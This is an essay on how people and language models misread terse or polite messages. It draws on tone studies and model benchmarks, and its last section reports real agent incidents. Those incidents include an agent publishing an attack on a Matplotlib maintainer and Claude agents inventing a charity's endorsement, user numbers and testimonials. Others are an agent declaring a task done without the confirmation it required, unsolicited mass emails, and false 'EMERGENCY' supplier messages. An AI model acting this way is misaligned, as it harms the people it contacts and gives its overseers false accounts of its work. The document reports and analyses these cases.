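*Oops! How sarcastic emails fall flat* (Jarrett, 2006) summarises two further experiments that provide more direct evidence. In one, senders who first read their sarcastic message aloud in a neutral tone were better at judging how often readers would miss the sarcasm. In the other, people emailed jokes, and those who had just watched a performance of the joke were more likely to overestimate how funny the recipient would find it. In both, the researchers changed only what senders had recently heard, and this changed what senders expected readers to understand.

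The overconfidence appeared whether or not sender and recipient knew each other well, and recipients also overestimated their ability to recognise the tone. Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes a later study by Riordan and Trichtinger, in which participants wrote emails meant to convey a particular emotion and sent them to friends and strangers. Readers were very confident about their interpretations, especially of friends' emails, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A contributor who feels certain that a maintainer is angry therefore can't treat that certainty as evidence of anger.

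Sarcasm is an unusually hard test because the writer means the opposite of what they write, so the 56% figure doesn't measure how often people misread a plain refusal. The finding about writers is more relevant to the maintainer, who may have felt friendly when typing "Closing" and assumed that this was obvious.

### Does email sound colder than the writer intends?

Byron (2008), in *Carrying too heavy a load*, argues that people at work often read emails as more neutral or more negative than the sender intended. According to Butcher's explanation of this idea in *You Aren't as Good at Writing Emails as You Think You Are*, positive messages seem neutral and neutral ones seem negative. Readers can't hear the writer's voice or see their face, so they look for emotion in other cues. Newswise's *A drawback of email miscommunication* lists exclamation marks, capital letters and message length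 among them. Byron warns that writers who focus only on the task can be so terse that they seem rude, and recommends adding a pleasantry, even a trite one.

Byron's article proposed a theory without testing it, and Pollmann and Roos tested it with real messages. In their first study, participants found a text conversation in which they had suggested doing something with a friend, and rated the friend's answer from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive). The friend then rated how positive they had meant the answer to be. The second study did the same with emails from colleagues, managers, teachers and students.

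| Messages | Pairs | Intended, on average | Perceived, on average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 171 | 7.39 | 7.25 | 0.33 |
| Emails | 61 | 6.92 | 7.07 | 0.38 |

On average, readers did not find the messages more negative than the senders intended. The researchers ruled out an average shift of more than half a point in either direction and concluded that people interpret the tone of everyday messages correctly.

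This is good evidence against a general tendency to read ordinary messages too negatively, but it doesn't show that people read individual messages well, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The correlations between intended and perceived tone are modest, and the published figures imply that the gap between the two ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for texts and 1.6 for emails. Some of that variation is noise, since both people rated the message from memory. Most of the messages were also positive, which tends to lower a correlation.

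The choice of messages matters too. Participants in the email study had to pick an email they felt comfortable sending back to its author, which probably excluded most emails that had offended them. Senders answered for only 61 of the 361 readers, and those 61 had rated their emails at 7.07 on average, compared with 6.62 for all 361. The emails averaged 113 words and came from people the readers knew. Message length made no difference to misreading in the text study, but neither study provides much evidence about how people read a five-word refusal from a stranger.

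Pollmann and Roos also discuss a study with the opposite selection, in which Sillars and Zorn (2021) asked people for work emails they had found negative. Recipients rated these emails at 5.09 on a seven-point scale of negativity, while outside observers gave them 4.5, and nobody asked the senders what they had meant. One of the emails told all staff to work at least two Sundays a month. An outsider would need to know that the recipient went to church on Sundays to see why it hurt. The observers may have missed the context, so the gap doesn't prove that recipients exaggerated.

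Byron's theory therefore seems to overgeneralize about cheerful messages between acquaintances. These studies don't show whether it holds for curt or unwelcome messages between strangers, which are the kind an agent is likely to get from a maintainer.

### What a full stop can mean

Even punctuation can look hostile if readers don't expect it. In *Texting insincerely*, Gunraj, Drumm-Hewitt and colleagues studied the full stop at the end of a short reply. According to Feeney (2015), 126 undergraduates read exchanges presented as text messages and as handwritten notes. They judged a texted reply less sincere when it ended with a full stop, but the full stop made no difference in the handwritten notes.

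The same laboratory later found that an exclamation mark made a text seem more sincere (*Text messages that end in a period seen as less sincere*, 2015). PsyPost describes another study that found that punctuation in text messages often conveys negativity.

The contrast between texts and notes suggests that the full stop's meaning comes from people's habits. The Conversation's *Why does using a period in a text message make you sound* says that many people leave out the full stop when they text, especially after a single sentence. AWP's *Punctuation Can Influence Meaning of Text Messages, Recent Study Finds* mentions a 2007 study in which students punctuated the end of only 39% of their sentences in texts and instant messages. When most people omit a mark, a reader may suspect that someone who includes it did so on purpose.

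These experiments used invented exchanges and all came from one laboratory. Celia Klin, who led the work, told Binghamton University that future studies might examine the relationship between the texters and the formality of the topic. Both could matter a lot on a software project's website, where people usually punctuate their sentences. Regulars probably read nothing into the two full stops in the maintainer's reply, but a contributor who mostly texts could find them cold.

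### An inference about other people's habits

A reader who wonders whether the maintainer is annoyed is estimating a probability, and invented numbers can show where the estimate goes wrong. Suppose that 10% of closures come from an annoyed maintainer, that 80% of annoyed maintainers write tersely, and that 60% of the others in this project do too because everyone is busy. One contributor knows this, but another comes from a company where people soften every refusal and assumes that only 10% of maintainers who aren't annoyed write tersely.

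If *q* is the share of the others who are terse, then by Bayes' rule

P(annoyed | terse) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × *q*).

The table works this out for 100 closures.

| Share of the others who are terse | Terse and annoyed | Terse but not annoyed | Probability of annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the project's real habit) | 8 | 54 | 8/62, or 13% |
| 10% (the newcomer's assumption) | 8 | 9 | 8/17, or 47% |

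Both contributors reason correctly. They agree about how often maintainers get annoyed and how annoyed maintainers write, and differ only in their assumptions about how maintainers write when they aren't annoyed. For the first contributor, the terse wording raises the probability of annoyance only from 10% to 13%. The second thinks the maintainer is about as likely to be annoyed as not. The second contributor's mistake is about all the closures this contributor has never seen, so reading the five words more closely wouldn't correct it.

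A newcomer can't measure *q* directly, because those closures aren't labeled with the maintainer's mood, but can count how many are terse. In this project it would be 62 out of 100. If only 10 closures in 100 come from annoyed maintainers, then at most 10 of the 62 terse ones do, which is 16%. The newcomer's estimate of 47% is therefore too high, no matter how often annoyed maintainers write tersely. A language model judging the tone of the same reply could use the same count.

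The contributor may have done something wrong even if the maintainer probably isn't annoyed. Calm maintainers also close submissions that ignore the guide, so the contributor still has to read it.

### What else changes the reading

A reader who knows the writer can judge a reply by that person's habits instead of the group's. If a particular maintainer writes tersely 80% of the time in any mood, the probability that a terse reply means they are annoyed stays at 10%. If the maintainer is usually chatty and writes tersely only 5% of the time when calm, the same five-word reply raises the probability to 64%. But familiarity helps only if the reader has noticed such habits, and the studies of email suggest that friends are often more confident than they should be.

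The evidence on status is mixed. Pollmann and Roos report that Sillars and Zorn found that people read emails from higher-status senders too negatively, but their own study found no such effect. They also cite research in which readers judged lower-status senders more harshly for breaking a norm, for example by opening with "Hi" and no name. Status may also affect writers. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Galinsky and colleagues in which 42 students imagined sending a sarcastic email about a bad restaurant. Those who had first written about a time when they had power over others were more likely to assume that the recipient would recognise the sarcasm. The experiment was small, and recalling a moment of power is quite different from running a software project. But if the effect is real, people with power, whose curt messages matter most, may be especially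 bad at noticing how those messages sound.

A reader's culture affects which words seem to be missing from a short reply. Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews objections to Brown and Levinson from researchers who study Japanese and Chinese and see politeness there as largely a matter of acknowledging each person's social position. In Japanese, even "Today is Saturday" has no neutral version, because the speaker must choose a verb form that implies some relationship with the listener. A speaker who uses the expected form is following a rule, regardless of any threat to face. A reader used to such forms may notice their absence in an English message, even though English has no equivalent.

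Readers also judge a short reply by what is usual in the medium. One-word answers are common in a chat between colleagues but rare in a letter, where the same reply can seem cold. Misunderstandings are particularly likely when two people use the same website differently, for instance when a maintainer treats comments on a submission as a work log and the contributor treats them as correspondence.

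Finally, readers differ in how much hostility they expect. The Conversation's *It's all too easy to be offended by an innocent work email* describes a "negative intensification bias", in which people read unintended negativity into an email or exaggerate a slight hint of it. Researchers often study such tendencies with short ambiguous scenarios. In one that Pollmann and Roos describe, a friend asked to talk on the phone replies "maybe later", and participants rate how likely they would be to think the friend doesn't want to talk to them. Such studies have found that people who score high on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative feelings, interpret ambiguous situations more negatively. Neuroticism did not predict who misread a text message in Pollmann and Roos's own data, but their texts were mostly friendly answers, which may have left little room for suspicion.

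In the worked example, a contributor who expects hostility starts from a figure higher than 10%. If they believe that annoyed maintainers account for 30% of closures, but know how often maintainers who aren't annoyed are terse, they would put the probability of annoyance at 36%. A contributor who also underestimates how often the others are terse would put it at 77%, and might well send an angry reply to a maintainer who had felt nothing about the first message.

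## How do language models read terse and brusque messages?

A language model can misread a short message in at least three ways. It may mistake brevity for hostility. When a maintainer writes "Closing. See the contributing guide.", an agent may send a long apology or reply in kind. It may also miss the displeasure behind polite words. If the agent proposes a redesign and the maintainer replies "That's certainly one approach", the agent may start work on the redesign. Finally, it may treat a short answer as broader permission than the maintainer gave. If the agent asks whether it should look for the same bug in other files and the maintainer replies "Sure.", the agent may rewrite eleven files when the maintainer approved only a search.

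Reducing one of the first two errors can increase the other, because a model that suspects displeasure more readily will miss less of it but also imagine more of it. A fair test therefore needs messages that are merely short as well as messages that hide displeasure, since a model that always assumed displeasure would do perfectly on the second kind. The third error has little to do with mood, because an agent can correctly recognise that the maintainer is cheerful and still be wrong about what "Sure" allows.

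### Polite words and polite meanings

Models do best with words that openly signal politeness. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models explain their answers as experts would. In the politeness task, a model rates a snippet of conversation from 1 to 5 and explains its rating. A second model, GPT-5 mini, splits the explanation into claims and grades them against a list of politeness cues that psychologists have approved.

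The psychologists then checked a sample of the grades. They agreed with GPT-5 mini when a claim pointed to an explicit cue, such as a speaker saying "thank you" or softening a request with "please". They disagreed more often about cues that depend on context. GPT-5 mini gave too much credit to "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which don't always express politeness. It also fully accepted a claim that "we" conveyed solidarity, although the speaker used "we" to refer to an institution.

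This is indirect evidence about reading tone, since it concerns one model's grading of claims about politeness. The psychologists also looked at only 10 to 20 examples. The ratings themselves are more direct evidence. An updated version of the study gave 100 snippets to six models available in January 2026. The table shows each model's typical error (root mean squared error) and its average explanation score, out of a maximum of 1.

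| Model | Typical error, in points | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.02 | 0.89 |

An error of nearly a point is large on a five-point scale. If the correct ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, always answering 3 would give a typical error of 1.41, which is worse than these models' error but not by a wide margin. The differences between the models are small enough to be chance. Telling the models to reason step by step increased the error of five of the six, also by amounts that could be chance.

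Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest error and the best explanations. A model can evidently identify the right kind of cue and still misjudge how polite the whole message is. Havaldar and colleagues also found no consistent link between accuracy and explanation quality in their other tasks, which included medicine and cosmology. An agent's sensible explanation of why a maintainer sounded annoyed is therefore weak evidence that the maintainer was annoyed.

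Even "please" is not a reliable sign of politeness. In *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013), people rated written requests as polite when "please" came in the middle, as in "Could you please", but impolite when it came first. "Please do this" is a direct instruction, which can make the "please" seem insincere. A model that learned to count polite words would misjudge requests that start with "please".

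The same research found that requests seemed polite when hedged and impolite when they stressed facts. A model trained on human writing and ratings could learn this association and apply it to messages where bluntness is normal, such as a list of faults in code.

### Veiled criticism and plain criticism

Some researchers have searched for messages that models misjudge. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, used one model to find weaknesses in another, the target. The first model analyzed the target's right and wrong answers, identified a possible weakness and wrote new questions to exploit it. Another model checked that each question was sound. The researchers kept the questions that the target got wrong and sorted the failures into types.

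The paper's work on politeness started from a set of messages in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, rated from −2 (very impolite) to +2 (very polite). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble with superficially polite sarcasm, Llama 3.3 70B with facts mixed with condescension, and o3-mini with assertive but polite criticism. The paper also gives three examples that GPT-4o mini got wrong.

| Message | Correct rating | GPT-4o mini's rating |
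|---|---|---|
| Thanks someone for their insights, then remarks that their understanding could improve, especially of complex issues (in Chinese) | −1 | +1 |
| Complains of finding only vague opinions, and adds, "Truly, what a treasure trove of knowledge!" | −1 | +1 |
| Points out that recent edits to an article might mislead readers about dates, and recommends checking the sources | −1 | −2 |

In the first two examples, the model missed displeasure behind polite words. The third is closer to reading hostility into plain speech, but the model only overstated the rudeness, since the "correct" rating was already on the impolite side. That rating is debatable, because the writer acknowledges the editor's effort and gives a reason for the criticism, and many people would find nothing rude in the message. Models also wrote and checked these ratings, so a disagreement between GPT-4o mini and the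 "correct" answer is partly a disagreement between models.

Because the researchers kept only the failures, the examples show that such errors happen but not how often. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study with more capable ones. These types of error are still worth testing for, but current models may make them at a different rate or not at all.

For *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 short scenes, each ending in a remark that is easy to misread, and asked seven models to choose which of eight basic emotions the speaker feels. The models chose the accepted emotion only about 25% of the time, twice the rate expected from random guessing. The researchers put human agreement with the majority at 54%. Neither worked examples nor instructions to reason step by step helped the models much.

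The low human figure shows how uncertain the right answers are. All three annotators agreed on only 14% of the scenes. In one of these, a programmer accidentally undoes most of a day's work, and a teammate sighs and says, "Well, that went... great." All three chose sadness, not anger. In another scene, someone whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says that it's fine and that they can make dinner again. The annotators split between sadness, surprise and joy. The accepted answer was sadness, so by this standard two of the three were also wrong. Chun and colleagues regard such disagreement as information about the remarks rather than carelessness by the annotators.

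The scenes reveal little about the first error, because the researchers deliberately chose remarks whose wording is misleading. A model that suspected trouble behind every pleasant sentence would hardly be penalized here, but it would be a nuisance on a software project, where most people who write "looks fine" probably mean it.

### The right direction and the wrong size

Most tests of how models read tone check only whether a model shifts its estimate in the right direction, not whether it shifts it by the right amount. In the earlier example of the two contributors, the newcomer who put the chance of annoyance at 47% was right that a terse reply made annoyance more likely but badly wrong about how much, since it raised the chance only slightly.

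Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, studied the impressions people give by stating a number exactly or approximately. In one scenario, Jamie's bicycle has been stolen, and an insurance agent asks what it cost. Jamie answers either "$500" or "about $500". In another version, a friend vaguely thinking of buying a bicycle asks the same question. In an earlier experiment by Mühlenbernd and two colleagues, 371 people rated speakers like Jamie from 1 to 7 on traits such as competence and helpfulness. Exact speakers seemed more competent, especially when the situation called for precision.

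The experiment produced ten such effects, five of the wording itself and five of how the situation changed the effect of the wording. Mühlenbernd asked three models for the same ratings and compared the effects using two measures. The effect size ratio (ESR) divides the model's effect by the human one, ignoring the sign:

ESR = |Δ_model| / |Δ_human|.

A ratio of 1 means the effects are equally large, and a ratio of 3 means the model exaggerates threefold. The calibration deviation score (CDS) is the average distance of these ratios from 1:

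CDS = average of |ESR − 1|.

The following invented figures show how much more competent an exact speaker seems than an approximate one, in points.

| | People | Model | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the insurance agent | 0.8 | 2.0 | |
| Talking to a friend | 0.2 | 1.0 | |
| Effect of the wording (average of the two) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.00 |
| Effect of the situation (difference between the two) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.67 |

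This model gets the direction of both effects right. It is 2.00 away from a perfect ratio on the first effect and 0.67 away on the second, so its CDS is 1.33.

The real models also got the direction of all ten effects right with every prompt, but they differed greatly on the size of the effects. The table gives the CDS for each model with four prompts, and lower scores are better.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
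|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions as people | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Consider alternative wordings | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| Consider the speaker's knowledge and motives | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro exaggerated most, often by a factor of two or three. The CDS penalizes exaggeration more than understatement, because a ratio can rise without limit but can't fall below 0. A model that drew no social inferences and gave every speaker the same rating would have a ratio of 0 for every effect and a CDS of 1, which is better than Gemini's 1.48. The CDS therefore means little unless the model also gets the directions of the effects right. Dividing by a small human effect also magnifies any error in measuring that effect.

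The prompts came from theories of how listeners work out what speakers mean. In one theory, listeners compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said instead. The prompt based on it gave the model a worked example of this reasoning and made Claude and Gemini exaggerate more. In another theory, listeners ask what the speaker knew and wanted. The prompt based on that theory told the model to list two or three plausible reasons for the wording before rating the speaker, and greatly reduced the exaggeration. Only the prompt combining both lowered the score of all three models, though it helped Gemini much less than the second prompt alone did.

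Mühlenbernd concludes that thinking about a speaker's possible motives moderates a model's judgement, but the wording of the prompt allows a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for a "balanced social evaluation", which could push ratings towards the middle of the scale and shrink the differences between them, whether or not the model had considered motives. It also told the model to reply with only a number, so it isn't clear that all the models listed the reasons. The prompt didn't help GPT-4o mini, which hardly exaggerated to begin with.

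If the result carries over to short replies, an agent that compares "Closing" with the kinder message the maintainer could have written may become surer that the maintainer is angry. A simple precaution would be to list reasons for the brevity first, such as a long queue of submissions or a habit of writing that way, which may lead the agent to a milder conclusion. But the study tested only numbers in six scenarios, and Mühlenbernd notes that politeness remains to be tested. All three models are also out of date.

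However, a tendency to exaggerate would fit other evidence. In Rai and colleagues' survey of norm violations, models predicted more disapproval than people did. Mühlenbernd cites research in which models standing in for human participants got the direction of psychological effects right but overestimated their size by a factor of two to ten. A model with this tendency would detect slight irritation in a terse reply, as a person might, but interpret it as strong irritation.

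### Rude users and correct answers

Studies from late 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether models answer better or worse when the user is rude. The studies typically ask a model the same factual questions in polite and rude wording and count the correct answers.

Comparing a model's answers to polite and rude versions of a factual question doesn't measure whether it understands tone. A model can recognise an insult and still give the same answer, because the capital of Australia doesn't depend on how rudely someone asks for it. Another model might not recognise the insults at all and do worse only because they add irrelevant words to the question. The tone of a maintainer's reply, however, can change what the agent should do next, so a test of understanding would have to check whether the agent's next message suits what the maintainer meant.

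### Refusals that sound like openings

The studies of tone don't cover the third error, because they are about what a speaker feels, not what the speaker has agreed to. Chun and colleagues mention a junior employee who tells a manager, "Sure, I'll handle the extra work this weekend." The remark could be sincere, reluctant or resentful, but in each case the employee has agreed to work this weekend and has said nothing about the next one.

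Abbaschian describes two cases in which a listener mistakes a refusal for something else. In the first, someone answers an invitation with "I've got a class at noon," and the listener hears only a fact about the timetable and assumes the invitation is still open. In the second, a manager says of a proposal, "That would be very difficult." A colleague who is used to blunter refusals realizes that the manager is doing more than giving information, but takes the remark as a request for help with the difficulty.

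An agent with a task to finish could easily make the second mistake. If a maintainer writes that a change "would be hard to review", the agent might split it into twelve smaller changes and submit them all, believing this solves the maintainer's problem. These cases are invented, so they illustrate the error but don't show how often models make it.

Silence carries the same risk. People understand each other partly by acknowledging what the other says, and Abbaschian points out that they readily take silence for agreement. If an agent writes "I'll go ahead unless anyone objects" and gets no reply, it has little evidence that the volunteers agree, especially if they haven't opened the message.

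### How one misreading grows

A single misreading does limited damage if somebody corrects it. Abbaschian sorts the causes of misunderstanding into eleven mechanisms. Eight mainly create a gap between what one person meant and what the other understood, and two mainly widen an existing gap. The last is a failure of repair, in which people don't notice the gap or don't close it.

Explaining someone's behaviour by their character or attitude instead of their situation usually widens an existing gap, but it can also create one. In one of Abbaschian's invented cases, a person short of time sends a brief text in response to a colleague's detailed analysis, and the colleague concludes that the sender is dismissive. The text hides the haste that a voice might have revealed, and the colleague doesn't ask about it, so neither of them discovers the misunderstanding.

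The maintainer's reply shows what can happen over the following turns:

1. The maintainer, who is busy but not annoyed, closes the submission and points to the guide.
2. The agent decides that it has given offence. It writes three paragraphs of apology and asks what it did wrong.
3. The maintainer has already answered that question. The apology suggests that the agent still hasn't read the guide, and it takes time to read. The maintainer replies, "It's in the guide."
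4. The agent takes the second short reply as proof that the maintainer was angry all along, and apologises again.

By the third turn the maintainer really is irritated. The agent was mistaken when it first thought so, but acting on that belief made it true, so nothing in the later messages will reveal the original mistake. To find the mistake, the agent would have to reread the first reply and consider what else it could have meant.

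Misreadings can also grow as messages pass from one agent to another. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry, without making clear whether the ministry should prepare for something or do it. The assistant picks the more drastic reading. The ministry's assistant then takes the letter for an order, when it could have been a query, and summarises it for the minister. The minister infers from the lack of hedging that the matter is urgent, but the hedging is missing only because the text is a summary.

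An agent can make a polite message seem brusque by summarizing it. Suppose a maintainer writes, "Thanks for this, but I'm afraid we can't take it before the release," and an agent reports to its owner, "Maintainer rejected the change." The summary leaves out the thanks, the regret and the suggestion that the answer might be different after the release. The owner sees only the brusque version and may tell the agent to reply accordingly.

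Whether an error survives depends on how likely each exchange is to expose it. If that probability is *c* and the exchanges are independent, an error survives *n* further exchanges with probability

(1 − *c*)ⁿ.

If each exchange has a 50% chance of exposing an error, only one error in eight survives three exchanges. If the chance is 10%, 73% survive. People may be less likely to expose an error when they are talking with an agent. Abbaschian reports an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016) in which people talked with a conversational program, either through a text interface or through a person who spoke its words aloud. They tried to clear up misunderstandings less often over text than in person, and less often still when they knew that a program had produced the words.

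A large misreading of a terse message may be easier to correct than a small one, because it can produce obvious contradictions. A maintainer who replies "Sure" and then finds that an agent has rewritten eleven files will probably object the same day. But an agent that reads a team's short replies as slightly cold may write to the team too cautiously for months without giving anyone a reason to ask why.

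## What has gone wrong when agents contacted people on their own?

In February 2026, an agent received a real rejection similar to the invented reply "Closing. See the contributing guide." and responded by attacking the maintainer in public. Other agents have sent unwanted thank-you notes to strangers, presented a charity's refusal as an endorsement, and emailed suppliers under the heading "EMERGENCY". The people these agents contacted had not agreed to take part in an experiment, so their reactions are more realistic than those in a simulated café. The causes are harder to identify, because no researcher controlled the conditions.

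### A rejected contribution to Matplotlib

Matplotlib is a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, found a small change that might make it faster. He reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that describing and measuring the improvement took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers reserve such tasks for new programmers, whom they can guide through their first contribution.

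An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code for the task. The agent ran on OpenClaw, agent-running software released only weeks earlier. Shambaugh closed the submission because Matplotlib's policy requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent then posted a comment that linked to an 1,100-word article it had published about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping". The comment, which Willison (2026) reproduces, ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

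The agent broke the project's published policy on AI contributions, which it could have avoided by reading the policy. It also broke a norm that few projects would think to write down, that people don't publish an attack on someone's character because that person turned down their work. The agent treated a decision made under a policy as evidence of the maintainer's prejudice, much like the colleague who took a hurried text as a sign of contempt.

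Shambaugh answered at length and with restraint. He wrote that a contributor who disagrees with a decision should first ask for an explanation. He added that an attack like this would normally lead to an immediate ban, which he chose not to impose. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's article.

The agent then published an apology, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. The agent called its response "personal and unfair", acknowledged that someone who thinks a decision is wrong should ask for clarification, and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. But it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain depended too much on the particular machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the change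 from anyone.

### Who was responsible for the attack?

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and described the project as a kind of social experiment. The operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to schedule its own work and blog often, so that the operator could read the blog instead of answering messages.

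The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported that people were criticising it, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional".

An employee who received the message "you respond, dont ask me" would probably still check before publicly denouncing someone. They would understand that they had permission to reply only within the usual limits. If the operator's account is true, the agent took a terse message as much broader permission than its author intended.

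The operator also released the agent's personality file, a plain-text description that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session and can edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, and included the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." But it also called for "charm over cruelty", and its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

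Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | It was active day and night for 59 hours, and its long posts appeared too fast for a person to have written them |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any time, and has released no full record of the agent's activity |
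| A person posed as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an agent do this before, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

The 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative file and then neglected the agent, or the agent may have made the file more combative through its own edits. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably between the two. The operator doesn't know when the instruction "Don't stand down" appeared.

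The evidence in the first row counts strongly against a human impostor but hardly at all against an operator who gave the order, because an agent told what to write can also write quickly and work through the night. The case against an order rests more on the operator's word and the agent's later behaviour. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. It also commented that only after the incident had its operator told it to stop arguing with maintainers. But it claimed in the same comment to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight.

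The target of the attack made a reasonable personal judgement of the odds, but a one-in-five chance that a person ordered it is too high to ignore. Willison also thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but noted how easily an owner could have prompted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* says that the agent "allegedly" published the post.

### A refusal that became an endorsement

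Agents in a project called AI Village had already caused trouble by email in 2025. The non-profit Sage runs the project with agents built on models from several companies. It gives them their own computers, email accounts and a group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. One goal that autumn was to "reduce global poverty as much as you can".

According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that helped people check which benefits they could claim. Four agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models, then emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International, a charity that works against hunger and poverty, replied. Two of its representatives turned the tool down in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

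Opus 4.1 understood its rejection. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this as a sign that the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, which gave them "social proof". The claim then grew as the agents wrote to other organisations:

- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and later that a senior director had tested it.
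- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and invented one or two other charities that were about to use it.
- Opus 4.1, which had read its own rejection correctly, eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally".

People normally soften a refusal with appreciation, as Ann did when she called the offer of coffee awfully sweet, and the recipient isn't supposed to quote the appreciation as a recommendation. Sonnet 4.5 did this in its first message to the other agents. The later claims were false, and anyone who had seen Heifer's replies could have refuted them. Opus 4.1 can't have forgotten the refusal, because its saved notes contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. AI Village found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning, and suggests that they held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

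The agents' next round of emails suggests that misreading Heifer was not the main problem. Their new goal was to make a popular daily puzzle game, and they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about it. There was no refusal to misunderstand this time, but most of the agents still began inventing facts after about five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had adopted the game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up user numbers and testimonials from teachers. Its reasoning described the user numbers only as a way "to demonstrate relevance". Even an agent that understood refusals perfectly might therefore have invented an endorsement, because endorsements help persuade people.

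Other models sent so few emails that it is hard to compare them. GPT-5 wrote seven and also invented endorsements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful ones. Most of the Claude agents were accurate at first, so Gemini might also have started making false claims if it had written more.

The four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. They had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Sage published this account on 21 November 2025 but stopped the agents from emailing strangers only after they did it again.

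### Thank-you notes at Christmas

On 22 December, Sage asked ten agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails, mostly to programmers and educators. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes how the agents tracked their progress in spreadsheets and checked that each email had reached the "Sent" folder. Most recipients didn't answer, and the agents interpreted the silence optimistically. One person, who runs a chair-caning business, wrote back warmly.

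On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, to thank him. Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent got Pike's address from the record of a change to Go's code, a method that works even when people hide their address on their profile. It then wrote six paragraphs about his career. As soon as the number of sent emails rose from 58 to 59, it announced that the act of kindness was complete, although Sage had said that an act needed the recipient's confirmation.

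Pike posted the email online with a message that ended, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." His complaint was mainly about the AI industry, which he accused of ruining the planet and society and then having a machine thank him for his work on simpler software. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied, "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov wrote to the agents that spamming people was not a kindness, and asked them to confirm that they had discussed this.

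The agents had broken a norm about other people's attention. A stranger's thank-you note is usually welcome because the writer chose the recipient and put some effort into the note. The agents' notes took no such effort, and the agents sent them to raise a total. Each recipient still had to open an email and decide what to do about it.

Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email on 26 December. AI Digest's story credits the recipients' complaints with changing the agents' behaviour, but one agent remarked that the complaints validated "Adam's new policy", so the ban was already in place by then. The agents then prepared to contribute to open-source projects instead, which would have taken up the time of many similar people, until Sage banned that as well. They wrote a guide to kindness based on consent only after this second ban. GPT-5.1 wrote the line "Kindness without the option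 to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile." After a suggestion from a member of the public, the agents also built a web form where people could ask for help.

The agents could therefore state a sensible principle, but only after two explicit prohibitions. When they first changed their plan, they followed the wording of the new rule but missed the reason for it.

### Emergencies at a café

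In April 2026, the San Francisco startup Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona in charge. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that people made the coffee while Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, handled almost everything else, including hiring and stock. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

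Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and far too many napkins (6,000) and rubber gloves (3,000). According to Andon Labs, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona often follows a mistake by sending suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. A sender who uses that subject line is asking the supplier to put other customers aside, and people expect a good reason for that. Ordering too many napkins isn't one, and a supplier who receives several of these emails will probably stop believing them.

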